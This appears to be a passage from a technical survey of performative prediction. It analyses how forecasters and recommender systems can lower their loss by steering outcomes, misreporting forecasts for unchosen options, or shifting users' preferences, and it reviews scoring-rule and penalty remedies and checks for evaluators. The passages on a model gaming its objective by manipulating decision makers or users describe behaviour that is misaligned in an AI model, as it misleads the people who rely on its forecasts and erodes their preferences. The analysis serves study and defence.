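When effects accumulate, leaving one forecast in place for longer also strengthens the feedback. With α = 0.3 per week, the mean moves 51% of the way to the forecast in two weeks. This is more than half, so a forecaster scored at the end of the second week does best by forecasting 100%. An evaluator who measures α over one week could therefore conclude that steering gains little, even though it gains a lot over a longer period.

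Tsoy and colleagues conclude that minimising the performative risk can have larger side effects than methods that don't model the shift in the data. The arithmetic here is consistent with that, since retraining on past outcomes gives the honest forecast whenever the effect wears off. They also simulate forecasters who must estimate the feedback from data, which is relevant to whether a training procedure would learn to steer outcomes.

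### Losses that reward steering less

Squared loss is only one proper loss, and the choice matters. Let H(q) be the expected loss of a correct forecast when the event has probability q. For any smooth proper loss, a best forecast short of 0% or 100% satisfies

forecast − true probability = α × H′(q)/H″(q),

with the slope H′ and the curvature H″ taken at the forecast q. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains by moving the event, and the curvature measures how much a wrong forecast costs. For squared loss the ratio is q − 1/2, which gives the 5.25 points in the drug example.

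Logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared loss does. With α = 0.45 and an undisturbed probability of 60%, the best forecast under logarithmic loss is about 78%, which moves the true probability to 68%. Under squared loss, the best forecast is 100%, which moves it to 78%. Steering still lowers the logarithmic loss by 0.0208 compared with honest forecasting, slightly more than the 0.0201 that honest forecasting gains over always saying 50%.

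For yes-or-no events, other losses can bring the best report as close as one likes to a correct one, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves this, and also proves that it is impossible with more than two outcomes. One way to do it is to set H(q) to −e^(kq) plus any constant, which makes the ratio above 1/k everywhere and the bias α/k. With α = 0.45 and k = 50, the best forecast for the 60% event is 61.6% and the true probability is 60.7%.

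The drawback is a very lopsided loss. With k = 50, it penalizes a small error on a 90% event about three million times as much as the same error on a 60% event, so training on many events would do little to correct errors on the less likely ones. With k = 10 the ratio is 20 to 1, but the best forecast rises back to 68.2%. In toy simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the prediction error was often more than 5 to 10%.

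### How far to trust a linear response

Almost any smooth response is close to a straight line over a short enough distance, so the linear model is justified when feedback is weak and forecasts stay near the undisturbed probability. Tsoy and colleagues justify it only for weak feedback. The large gains come from strong feedback and forecasts of 100%, where this justification fails. Suppose α is 0.45 near the honest forecast, but no forecast can move the event's probability more than 3 points from 60%, perhaps because people stop believing extreme forecasts. The best forecast is then 66.7% instead of 100%, and the gain is about 0.0056 instead of 0.02.

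With strong negative feedback, the linear formula can't hold over the whole range of forecasts. If the undisturbed probability is 90% and α is −0.5, a forecast of 0% would raise the probability to 135% under the formula.

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* provides some evidence for linearity from laboratory experiments on television viewers. Viewers' ratings of programs moved toward the rating the recommender had displayed, and the effect was continuous and linear over a range of distortions. But viewers gave these ratings straight after viewing, and people may shift a rating more easily than a decision to buy or vote. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, so a forecaster who exaggerates openly may lose the influence that made exaggeration worthwhile. The model leaves out this possibility by keeping α fixed.

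Researchers have also modeled other ways that outcomes respond to predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), on detecting such effects by intervention, notes that some models let a prediction change the outcome only for misclassified cases. In its own example, a lender that predicts insolvency and refuses a loan may cause the insolvency, because the loan would have kept the firm running. Lending decisions often depend on a threshold, so the response can jump instead of changing linearly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) lets the outcome depend on the prediction in any way, including moving away from it. By contrast, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, keep linear shifts for outcomes and extend the analysis to features.

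An evaluator can estimate α, instead of assuming a value, by raising a random half of the forecasts by 10 points and comparing how often the event happens in each half. If α is 0.3, the difference will be 3 points, and detecting that reliably takes about four thousand people in each half. The estimate applies only to forecasts about as far from the honest one as those in the trial.

### Groups that disappear under plain retraining

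In the model of Tsoy and colleagues, the two groups at 60% and 40% move further apart only if the forecaster seeks the lowest performative risk. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary retraining can have a comparable effect when people can leave the population. In that paper, "polarization" means one group crowding out the others rather than groups moving apart.

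Their simplest example has two groups, A and B. The outcome is always 1 in group A and always 0 in group B, and A makes up 70% of users. The model predicts one number for everyone, and under squared loss the best number is the average, 0.7. This gives group A a loss of 0.09 and group B a loss of 0.49. Each round, A's share of users grows by a tenth of the difference between the two losses, and B's shrinks by the same amount. A's share therefore rises to 74% after the first round. Retraining moves the prediction to 0.74, which raises B's loss, and A's share rises to 78.8%. By the sixth round group B is gone, and the average loss has fallen from 0.21 to zero.

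The loss fell because the badly served people left, not because anyone became easier to predict, and the procedure used only the current data. An evaluator who looks only at current users would think the model had become perfect, so it is worth checking who has stopped using the system before crediting the model with a gain.

In the other example, each group's share of the population stays fixed, but people can raise their scores to pass a threshold. Group A, again 70% of the population, can raise its scores far more than group B can. Retraining raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625 to offset A's extra effort. The model is then right about everyone in A but only 88% of B, and it rejects almost a quarter of the people in B who qualify.

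Some standard remedies can stop retraining from settling. Penalising the variance of the groups' losses can destroy the convexity that retraining needs, and training for the worst plausible mix of groups can make the model swing between two values forever. Jin and colleagues instead propose penalising the squared loss of each group or each person, or giving more weight to groups with higher losses. They prove that retraining with any of these converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and to their own previous state. For the group penalty, they also prove that a heavier penalty never widens the gap in loss between groups, assuming the larger group always has the lower loss and a wider gap in loss leads to a wider gap in the groups' shares.

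The paper's own two-group example doesn't meet the convergence conditions, because each round's shares carry over in full to the next. Adding the group penalty at a strength of 1 lowers the first forecast from 0.7 to about 0.63, so A's share rises to 72.5% instead of 74%. But at any strength, the forecast stays above 0.5 as long as A is the majority, so the penalty only delays B's disappearance.

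Jin and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic data, credit records with borrowers grouped by age, and images of handwritten digits. Retraining without a penalty produced the largest gaps in loss, and stronger penalties reduced them. On the digits, they used a neural network that the theorems don't cover, and two of the three methods were unstable at the strongest setting. They simulated how people respond to the model even when the data were real. The tests therefore support the remedies under the assumed response, but they are not evidence that users of real lending or recommendation systems leave in this way.

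## Checking whether a forecast can lead people to an easier-to-predict outcome

A forecast can lower the loss by leading people to choose options with more predictable results, even if it doesn't change how noisy any outcome is. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a road, Route A, where jams are hard to predict. A forecaster who announces a terrible jam there sends drivers to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecast for Route B is accurate, and nobody finds out that the Route A forecast was false.

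### When misreporting an option pays

Proper scoring rules, such as squared loss and logarithmic loss, are the usual safeguard against misreporting. If L(q, p) is the expected loss of forecast q when the true probability is p, a rule is proper when L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for every p and q. Squared loss and logarithmic loss are also *strictly proper*, meaning the two sides are equal only when q = p.

The definition of a strictly proper scoring rule compares different forecasts of one event, not the losses of different events. No such rule can give all events the same expected loss when they are forecast correctly, because that loss, L(p, p), is strictly concave in p. Its value for a 50% event is higher than the average of its values for a 25% event and a 75% event, so at least one of those two has a lower expected loss than the 50% event. A forecaster who can influence which event takes place can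 therefore reduce expected loss by making an easier-to-predict event happen.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. In business terms, a company can run campaign A, which succeeds 50% of the time, or campaign B, which succeeds 25% of the time. It asks a forecaster for both chances and runs the campaign with the higher forecast. Honest reports lead it to run A, and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company runs B, and the loss is

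0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

The forecaster's loss falls by a quarter, and the company's chance of success falls by half.

The forecast for B is correct, so comparing it with the results shows no error. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision maker can evaluate only the forecast for the chosen action, because the outcomes of the other actions are never observed. The error is zero under both sets of reports, and the loss falls only because there is less irreducible uncertainty.

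The first-order test at a stable model also misses this gain. A small change to the honest forecasts doesn't change the company's choice, so the data term is zero. The gain appears only when the forecast for A drops below 25%. The dishonest pair of forecasts is also stable, because the company never runs A and so retraining has no results that could correct the 20% forecast for A.

An evaluator who knows the true chances can check directly whether steering pays. If the better option succeeds with probability p and the worse one with probability q, steering people to the worse one saves

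p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q)

A forecaster gains by moving people from a better option to a worse one exactly when the two options' chances of success add up to less than 100%. Moving people from an 80% option to a 10% option therefore helps the forecaster, but moving them to a 30% option does not. If the best option succeeds less than half the time, every worse option is easier to predict.

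If the evaluator doesn't know the true chances, the company has to try the option that looks worse to test its forecast. About 20 trials of campaign A would usually be enough to show that a forecast of 20% is too low when the truth is 50%. By the company's own forecasts, each trial lowers the chance of success by only 5 points. A forecaster could make that drop look larger by reporting 1% for A, but then a handful of successes would show that the forecast was false.

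The conflict can be sharper when there are many possible outcomes. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example in which the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, a correct forecast of its outcome has a loss of 0.9 under the many-outcome version of squared loss. A correct forecast for the bad action has a loss of zero, so the expert always recommends the bad action.

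### What conditional forecasts repair

The company's forecaster gives a *conditional forecast*, a separate forecast for each action, as Boeken and colleagues propose for the social-distancing example. Climate scientists do the same when they project temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. If a forecast affects a campaign's success only by influencing which campaign the company runs, campaign A has a 50% chance of success whatever the forecaster reports, so a correct forecast exists.

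Boeken and colleagues call this property *forecast-invariance*. They prove that if we know which variables can affect which others, but not how, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditioning variables block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

That condition can easily fail. A low forecast for campaign A might discourage the staff who have to run it, so the forecast would affect A's success even after the company had chosen A. The list of options can also be too coarse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant. The forecaster can still influence which dish the professor orders, for instance by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which may lead them to order something cheap. Listing the dishes separately would remove that influence.

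Making forecasts conditional does not remove the incentive to misreport, as the campaign example showed. The false forecast there was for the option the company rejected, but the forecast for the chosen option can also be false. Suppose a hospital uses a new operation only if its forecast success rate is at least 95%, and otherwise uses the standard one. The new operation succeeds 90% of the time and the standard one 50%. With correct forecasts, the hospital uses the standard operation and the loss is 0.25. If the forecast for the new operation is 95%, the hospital uses it and the loss is only 0.0925, of which 0.0025 comes from the forecast being wrong. This misreport happens to help the patients, but the hospital is relying on a wrong success rate.

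Boeken and colleagues prove that such cases are unavoidable in general. Their impossibility theorem has three conditions:

- The outcome is forecast-invariant once we know the action.
- The forecast either fully determines the action or always leaves every action some chance.
- Under the scoring rule, some wrong forecast of an easy event has a lower expected loss than a correct forecast of a hard event. Squared loss meets this condition, as the hospital's figures show.

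According to the theorem, for any such rule, there is some way of responding to forecasts under which the forecast with the lowest expected loss is incorrect for the actions people take.

Occasionally choosing a patient's operation at random isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose the hospital assigns a fifth of its patients to one of the two operations by coin toss. With correct forecasts, 10% of all patients get the new operation, and the forecaster's loss is 0.234. With the 95% forecast, 90% get it, and the loss is 0.108.

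The theorem shows that no scoring rule works for every possible response to forecasts, but one may still work for a known response. The agent in the proof is contrived, since it takes the easy action only after one particular wrong forecast. But the hospital's threshold has the same effect, and decision makers often use thresholds. An evaluator therefore needs to know how people turn forecasts into actions before trusting a proper scoring rule to encourage honest forecasting.

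### Choosing among several self-fulfilling predictions

A forecaster who reports only correct forecasts may still have more than one to choose from. Suppose an event will happen with probability 50% if the forecast is 50%, and 95% if the forecast is 95%. Both forecasts are correct, but their expected squared losses are 0.25 and 0.0475. A forecaster who minimises the loss will choose 95%, whether or not the event is desirable.

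Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their model, a forecast of p makes the true probability

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, with expected squared losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster choosing among them to minimize this loss would avoid 60% but be indifferent between 10%, where the bank is probably safe, and 90%, where it is probably about to fail.

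The tie disappears if the forecaster can also exaggerate. Among low forecasts, the best is about 3%, which gives a true probability of 8.2% and a loss of 0.078. A forecast of 100% gives a true probability of 94.6% and a loss of 0.054, the lowest possible. Minimising the performative risk therefore means forecasting 100%, which makes the run very likely.

No strictly proper scoring rule can make 60% the preferred forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between others always scores worse than at least one of them. For a yes-or-no event, the preferred forecast is therefore either the lowest or the highest. This also holds for their near-honest exponential rules. A loss with H(q) = −e^(kq) favours the 90% forecast if q is the probability of a run, and the 10% forecast if q is the probability of no run. The designer must therefore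 already know which outcome is better when defining q.

In the bank model, retraining moves the forecast away from 60%, to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as safer, because the result depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on which outcome is easiest to predict. They show that prediction markets in which each trader has little weight also end up close to a self-fulfilling forecast. A 90% forecast is therefore not by itself evidence of steering, because retraining could have produced it too.

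The forecast that minimises performative risk is usually not self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a broad enough range, the best forecast is almost never exactly correct, except possibly when it gives some outcome zero probability. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

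One could therefore ask forecasters to be correct and ignore the loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that this is possible but has drawbacks. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the event happens in 70% of the cases where they forecast 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. The paper proves that a forecaster can always come close to calibration, within each of a wide range of groups of people, however outcomes respond to forecasts. This holds even if a small change in the forecast can change outcomes abruptly, as long as forecasts affect only outcomes and not people's features. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases observed. The method adjusts its forecasting rule as results come in, then forecasts each new case with a rule picked at random from those it used along the way.

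Choosing the forecast at random deals with jumps in how the true probability responds to the forecast. In the paper's example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a tiny amount more is right on average, since the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% after the second. Because the two forecasts are almost the same, no test that varies smoothly with the forecast can distinguish these forecasts from correct ones.

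These forecasts have a loss of about 0.25, the worst in the example. A forecast of 0% makes the true probability 1%, and a forecast of 100% makes it 99%, so either has a loss of 0.01. The paper concludes that matching outcomes is too weak a standard and that good predictors must steer the data. That follows if the goal is a low loss, but the 25-fold reduction comes entirely from the forecast making the event almost certain or almost impossible. The loss is the same either way, so people who care whether the event happens have no reason to choose between the two by loss.

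*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) proposes a method that learns the probability of each person's outcome under each possible decision. A decision maker can then openly choose an objective, such as accurate forecasts or more students graduating, and use these probabilities to find a good decision rule for it without retraining. The method requires data in which decisions were random, and it assumes that decisions change people's outcomes but not their features.

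### Changing what the forecaster earns

Randomisation can also fix the incentive if the scoring accounts for it. Chen and colleagues divide the loss by the probability that the decision maker would choose the action taken. Suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Dividing by these probabilities cancels out how often the company runs each campaign, so the expected total is the sum of the two losses. Honest reports give 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Reporting 20% for A raises the total to 0.5275, because A's forecast counts in full even though the company rarely runs A.

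The company must know these probabilities and must take every action some of the time, including terrible ones. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to that. If they make a bad action very unlikely, its rare results get an enormous weight, and training a model on them takes an enormous amount of data.

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead pay the expert with shares in the decision maker's project, each of which pays out in proportion to the decision maker's utility. Suppose a successful campaign is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the price of the next share always equals the number already bought, with fractions allowed. An expert who recommends A buys half a share, at which point the price reaches a share's expected value of 0.5. The purchase costs 0.125 and pays 0.25 on average, for a profit of 0.125. An expert who recommends B would buy a quarter of a share, for a profit of 0.031.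 The expert therefore recommends A, and the size of the purchase reveals A's chance of success.

In this example, the expert's profit is half a point for each success minus half the squared error, so the bonus for success outweighs the gain from choosing a more predictable campaign.

The drawback is that such payments can elicit little information. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a scoring rule always makes the best recommendation optimal for the expert, it can strictly reward the expert for correctly reporting only the expected utility of the action's results, and nothing else about them. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of one particular outcome, would encourage the expert to recommend actions for which that is easy to predict. With several experts, the decision maker must also stop them from selling shares they don't own, because an expert who did so would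 profit if the project went badly.

Boeken and colleagues show that a small reward for accuracy is safe if the actions differ enough in value. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecaster's reward can be the decision maker's utility plus Δ times a proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. In the campaign example the utilities differ by 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. With one minus the squared error as the score, the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 for honest reports and 0.4125 for steering the company to B. Steering would give the higher reward only if the score were multiplied by more than 4, so the theorem's limit is stricter than this example requires. In practice, it is hard to know Δ before asking for forecasts.

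All these payments assume that the decision maker can judge how good an outcome was. The decision maker can do this after the event, without writing down a complete utility function in advance. However, Hudson notes that an outcome might change what the decision maker values or make it impossible to report honestly. A forecaster could then gain by causing such an outcome. Boeken and colleagues also suggest penalizing forecasters only for their estimated error, which requires separating error from irreducible uncertainty.

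Hudson's own proposal, which doesn't use utility, has several forecasters make predictions for every action. Each forecaster's score is the average loss of the others minus its own loss, all measured on the action the decision maker takes, so the scores add up to zero. Steering the decision maker to a more predictable action lowers every forecaster's loss alike, so no forecaster gains on the others.

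Suppose the company has two forecasters and uses the more favourable of their forecasts for each campaign. If both report 20% for A and 25% for B, the company runs B and both score zero. If one of them honestly reports 50% for A instead, the company runs A. The honest forecaster then has a loss of 0.25 and the other has a loss of 0.34, so the honest forecaster scores 0.09. Joint misreporting is therefore not an equilibrium, because either forecaster can gain by changing their own report alone. Overstating B doesn't help either. A forecaster who reports 60% for B gets the company to run it, and then has a larger loss than a rival who reported 25%.

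Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they most prefer and all forecasts for it are correct. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this. Because the company takes the more favourable forecast, one honest forecaster can overrule others who understate how good the best action is.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If the company has never run campaign A and both forecasters wrongly believe that the campaign succeeds 20% of the time, neither has a reason to forecast anything else, so the competition would not expose the mistake. Forecasters trained on the same data could easily share such a mistake.

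Hudson also tested the idea on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could exploit each forecast's effect on the decision. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and utility both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The reduction was faster and larger than with training on outcomes that forecasts could not affect, provided the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of the model. Hudson says the next step is to test in more complex environments, especially with real data.

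## Checking whether a recommender gains by changing its users' preferences

A recommender predicts how people will respond to items and also influences which items they see. Like the forecaster who steers a company to the more predictable campaign, it can lower its loss by choosing items that get predictable responses. It may also be able to change users' preferences so that their responses become easier to predict.

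The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known claim of this kind in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms typically maximise the chance that a user clicks on the items they display. Russell argues that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to display what the user already likes. The algorithm can then display items that the user will very probably click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

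zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage and accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but doubts that existing ones did. Changing people is hard, so zdgroff expected any gain in predictability to be tiny compared with ordinary noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. A reply to the post points to a difficulty for anyone looking for evidence. Extreme political content attracts clicks immediately, so training might favour it even if it left people's views no more predictable.

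### Clicks and prediction error

Russell treats a more predictable user as one who clicks more, but maximising clicks and minimising prediction error are different objectives. Ashton and Franklin (2022) state the two incentives separately in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A recommender trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences, and a recommender can predict better if it makes its users more predictable.

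Suppose a user has a 90% chance of clicking on item A and a 1% chance of clicking on item B. With correct forecasts, the expected squared loss is 0.09 for A and 0.0099 for B. A recommender that maximises clicks shows A, and one that minimises prediction error shows B, which the user will almost certainly ignore. Expected loss is highest when the chance of a click is 50%, so the two objectives conflict over raising that chance when it is below 50% and agree when it is above.

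Russell's argument works if the change that makes a user more predictable also makes them more likely to click on something the recommender can show. Suppose a user clicks on half of the articles from both the left and the right, then becomes partisan and clicks on 90% of articles from one side and 10% from the other. By showing only the favoured side, the recommender raises the click rate from 50% to 90% and lowers the variance of each click from 0.25 to 0.09. If the user instead loses interest in politics and clicks on 10% of articles from either side, the variance falls by the same amount but the recommender loses 80% of its clicks.

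Many recommenders combine the two objectives. One part learns to predict responses with as little error as possible, and another shows the items with the highest predicted chance of a click. An evaluator needs to check both parts for gains from steering.

### Users who move toward what they like

To work out the gain for either objective, one needs a model of how recommendations change preferences. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's preferences p and each item q as arrows of length 1. Each coordinate could stand for a film genre, for example. The person's *affinity* for an item, which corresponds to a rating or to watching time, is the inner product p·q. This is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After the person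 sees item q, their preferences become

p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η is the step size. People therefore move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. The rule comes from earlier work by Hązła and colleagues on populations in which everyone sees the same content.

Before rescaling, each update multiplies the component of p along the item by 1 + η and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. It therefore divides the tangent of the angle between the person and item vectors by 1 + η.

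Suppose, in two dimensions with a step size of 1, a recommender repeatedly shows one item to two users who start at 60° and 120° from it. The first user moves toward the item, from 60° to 41° to 23°. The second user dislikes the item and moves away from it, from 120° to 139° to 157°. The angle between the two users grows from 60° to 133°.

Suppose that the chance of a click is (1 + p·q)/2, an assumption of this illustration and not of the paper. Over the two updates, the first user's chance rises from 75% to 96%, and the second user's falls from 25% to 4%. The two users end up opposed, and the irreducible uncertainty for each, which is the best achievable prediction loss, falls by almost 80%, from 0.1875 to 0.039.

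But the average click rate is still 50%. A recommender that minimised prediction error would gain a lot by showing both users this item, while one that maximised clicks would gain nothing. If the second user saw an item pointing the opposite way, both users would reach a click rate of 96%, again with an uncertainty of 0.039.

Dean and Morgenstern show that maximising affinity is almost trivial in this model. A recommender can pick any item within 90° of a user's preferences and keep showing it, because the user will come to like it. For the user who starts at 60°, affinity is 0.5 below its maximum of 1 at the first recommendation, 0.24 below at the second and 0.08 below at the third. Even over an unlimited number of recommendations, the shortfalls add up to only 0.86, which is the most that planning ahead could recover. Showing people something they already like is therefore nearly the best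 strategy for clicks, and the change in their preferences is a side effect.

The figures also help with zdgroff's objection. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 1, showing the item once raises the 60° user's affinity from 0.5 to only 0.504, whereas an item 30° from the user would have an affinity of 0.87. In the short run, finding better items raises affinity far more than changing the user does. After 100 showings of the first item, though, the affinity reaches 0.84, so a slow drift can eventually raise affinity almost as much as a much better match.

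If the recommender shows each user the closest available item, each user's preferences converge to that item. With fewer items than users, people with different initial tastes end up with the same ones. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. It homogenizes each group of neighbouring users and can occur without the whole population moving toward two poles.

### Ratings with constant noise

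Uncertainty falls in the two-user illustration because of its assumption about clicks. Dean and Morgenstern instead model a rating as the user's affinity plus random noise, which has the same distribution in every round whatever the affinity. Changing the user's preferences therefore shifts the average rating without changing how ratings vary around it, so it does not lower the loss of a forecaster who already predicts the average correctly.

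A forecaster that assumes preferences are fixed can even have a higher loss when they change. Suppose it always forecasts the affinity from the previous round. For the first user, its squared errors over the first three updates are 0.065, 0.026 and 0.004, and all three would have been zero if the user's affinity had not changed.

Star ratings fall between this model and clicks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance can be as high as 4 for a user whose average rating is 3, but at most 0.39 for one whose average is 4.9, so the noise cannot stay constant all the way to the ends of the scale. Before assuming that users with extreme preferences are easier to predict, an evaluator can check whether their responses vary less than those of users with moderate preferences.

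### Recommending without moving preferences

Repeatedly showing a user the item closest to their preferences still pulls those preferences toward it. To avoid this, Dean and Morgenstern pick each item at random, with probabilities that make the pulls balance around the user's starting preferences.

Suppose that two items lie 30° to either side of a user, and the recommender shows each of them half the time. Before rescaling, an average update multiplies the part of the preferences that points in the original direction by 1 + 0.75η, and any part at right angles by 1 + 0.25η. The original direction grows faster, so deviations from it tend to shrink. With items 60° to either side, the two multipliers swap places and the user drifts away. In general, the user's preferences converge to the direction with the largest average multiplier. The method needs several conditions:

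- Each recommendation must move people less than the one before, with a step size that shrinks roughly as one over the number of recommendations. With a constant step size, preferences never settle.
- The recommender must know the starting preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that noise-free ratings of sufficiently varied items determine them, at least among nearby candidates, but they leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work.
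- The starting preferences must be a weighted sum of the items, with positive weights and with disliked items reversed. Items far from the user must not carry too much of the weight.
- No two of the items shown may be more than 90° apart, and none may be more than 90° from the user.

Under these conditions, and with suitable constants in the step size, the accumulated gap between current and starting preferences grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, with high probability. The guarantee is weak in practice. For the items at 30°, at 95% confidence, the bound does not limit the user's deviation until after about 150,000 recommendations. That is the case even if one constant, which the paper shows only to be below 175, is as small as 1. Dean and Morgenstern note that some of the requirements could be relaxed, and their simulated users do converge.

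Leaving preferences alone also keeps prediction loss higher than it could be. In the click model from the illustration, an item at 30° has a 93% chance of a click, so the irreducible uncertainty stays at 0.0625. Showing only one of the two items would eventually remove nearly all of that uncertainty, so steering could gain at most 0.0625 per recommendation here.

### A recommender that plans ahead

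In Dean and Morgenstern's model, every user can reach an affinity of almost 1, so a recommender that maximises clicks has little reason to favour one set of preferences over another. It would have a reason if some preferences led to more engagement than others even when it served each user well. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) simulates users like this.

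The users' preferences are directions on a circle and start near 130°. At each step the recommender presents a *slate*, a mix of items, and the user picks one. Users are more likely to pick items close to their preferences. A parameter β measures how much more likely, and it depends on where their preferences are on the circle. It has peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so users near 270° choose much less randomly. Engagement is the affinity between the chosen item and the user's current preferences. For a slate that contains all directions equally, engagement averages 0.45 when β is 1 and 0.86 when β is 4. More predictable users produce higher engagement because they more reliably pick items that suit them.

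Users also shift their preferences towards the kinds of content they expect future slates to offer. They base this expectation on the current slate and overestimate how often its most common content will appear. A recommender can therefore change users' preferences by repeatedly offering them one kind of content.

Carroll and colleagues compared two recommenders. The short-horizon one maximises engagement with the next slate only, while the long-horizon one uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence of slates. They then scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if shown random slates.

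| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but the items its users chose had no value under their initial preferences. It pushed their preferences toward 270°, while those of users who saw random slates mostly drifted toward 80°. The short-horizon recommender also pushed users toward 270°, though less strongly. Adding a penalty that favors choices scoring well under users' initial and natural preferences largely prevented the long-horizon recommender from moving users away from them. Engagement fell by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

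This is the clearest support for Russell's mechanism among these models, but it shows only that the mechanism can work. Carroll and colleagues made part of the circle more predictable to create the incentive, and they say that real settings may lack it. Their recommenders also maximise engagement, so the results don't show how much prediction error would fall.

A platform cannot observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how those preferences shift from records of what each user saw and chose. They assume a formula that turns preferences into choices, then train a neural network to predict a user's next preferences, adjusting it until the choices its predictions imply match the recorded ones. To test a new recommender before deployment, they have it recommend a set of items, sample a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history and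 repeat. They average many such runs to forecast how preferences will change.

On 2,500 simulated histories held out of training, the network estimated preferences about as well as a calculation that used the users' true rule of change. Estimates for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender were much worse. Its estimated score by initial preferences was 1.28, when the true score was −0.08, and its estimated score by natural preferences was 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked below the penalised recommender on these estimates, but a platform relying on them would have greatly underestimated the shift.

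Ashton and Franklin object to using random slates to define which preference changes are natural, and more generally to ignoring what people want their own preferences to be. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a recommender that brought this about would look harmful if judged by initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. An evaluator who measures only whether and how far preferences moved will therefore learn whether the recommender steered users, but not whether those users would object.

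### Feedback loops without planning

A recommender can also make its users more predictable without ever considering its effect on them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number μ that can grow without limit in either direction. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so it is 50% when μ is 0, 73% when μ is 1 and 95% when μ is 3. Interest rises by δ when the user clicks on the item and falls by δ when the user ignores it. With δ = 0.01, raising μ from 1 to 3 takes about 280 showings on average and lowers the irreducible uncertainty from 0.197 to 0.045.

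Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item goes to an extreme and stays there if each showing changes it by a bounded amount, if strong interest grows on average by at least a fixed amount per showing, and if strong dislike deepens in the same way. This happens no matter what system chose the item, as long as the user keeps seeing it. The recommender can only speed this up or slow it down.

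The theorem covers less of the simulation than the paper claims. The simulation draws each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and the paper states that interest in every item will become extreme. But when δ is negative, clicking lowers interest, as if the user were getting bored. On average, interest then moves back toward zero, and the chance of a click stays close to 50%, where it is hardest to predict. Whether repeated exposure makes people more predictable therefore depends on whether it raises or lowers their interest.

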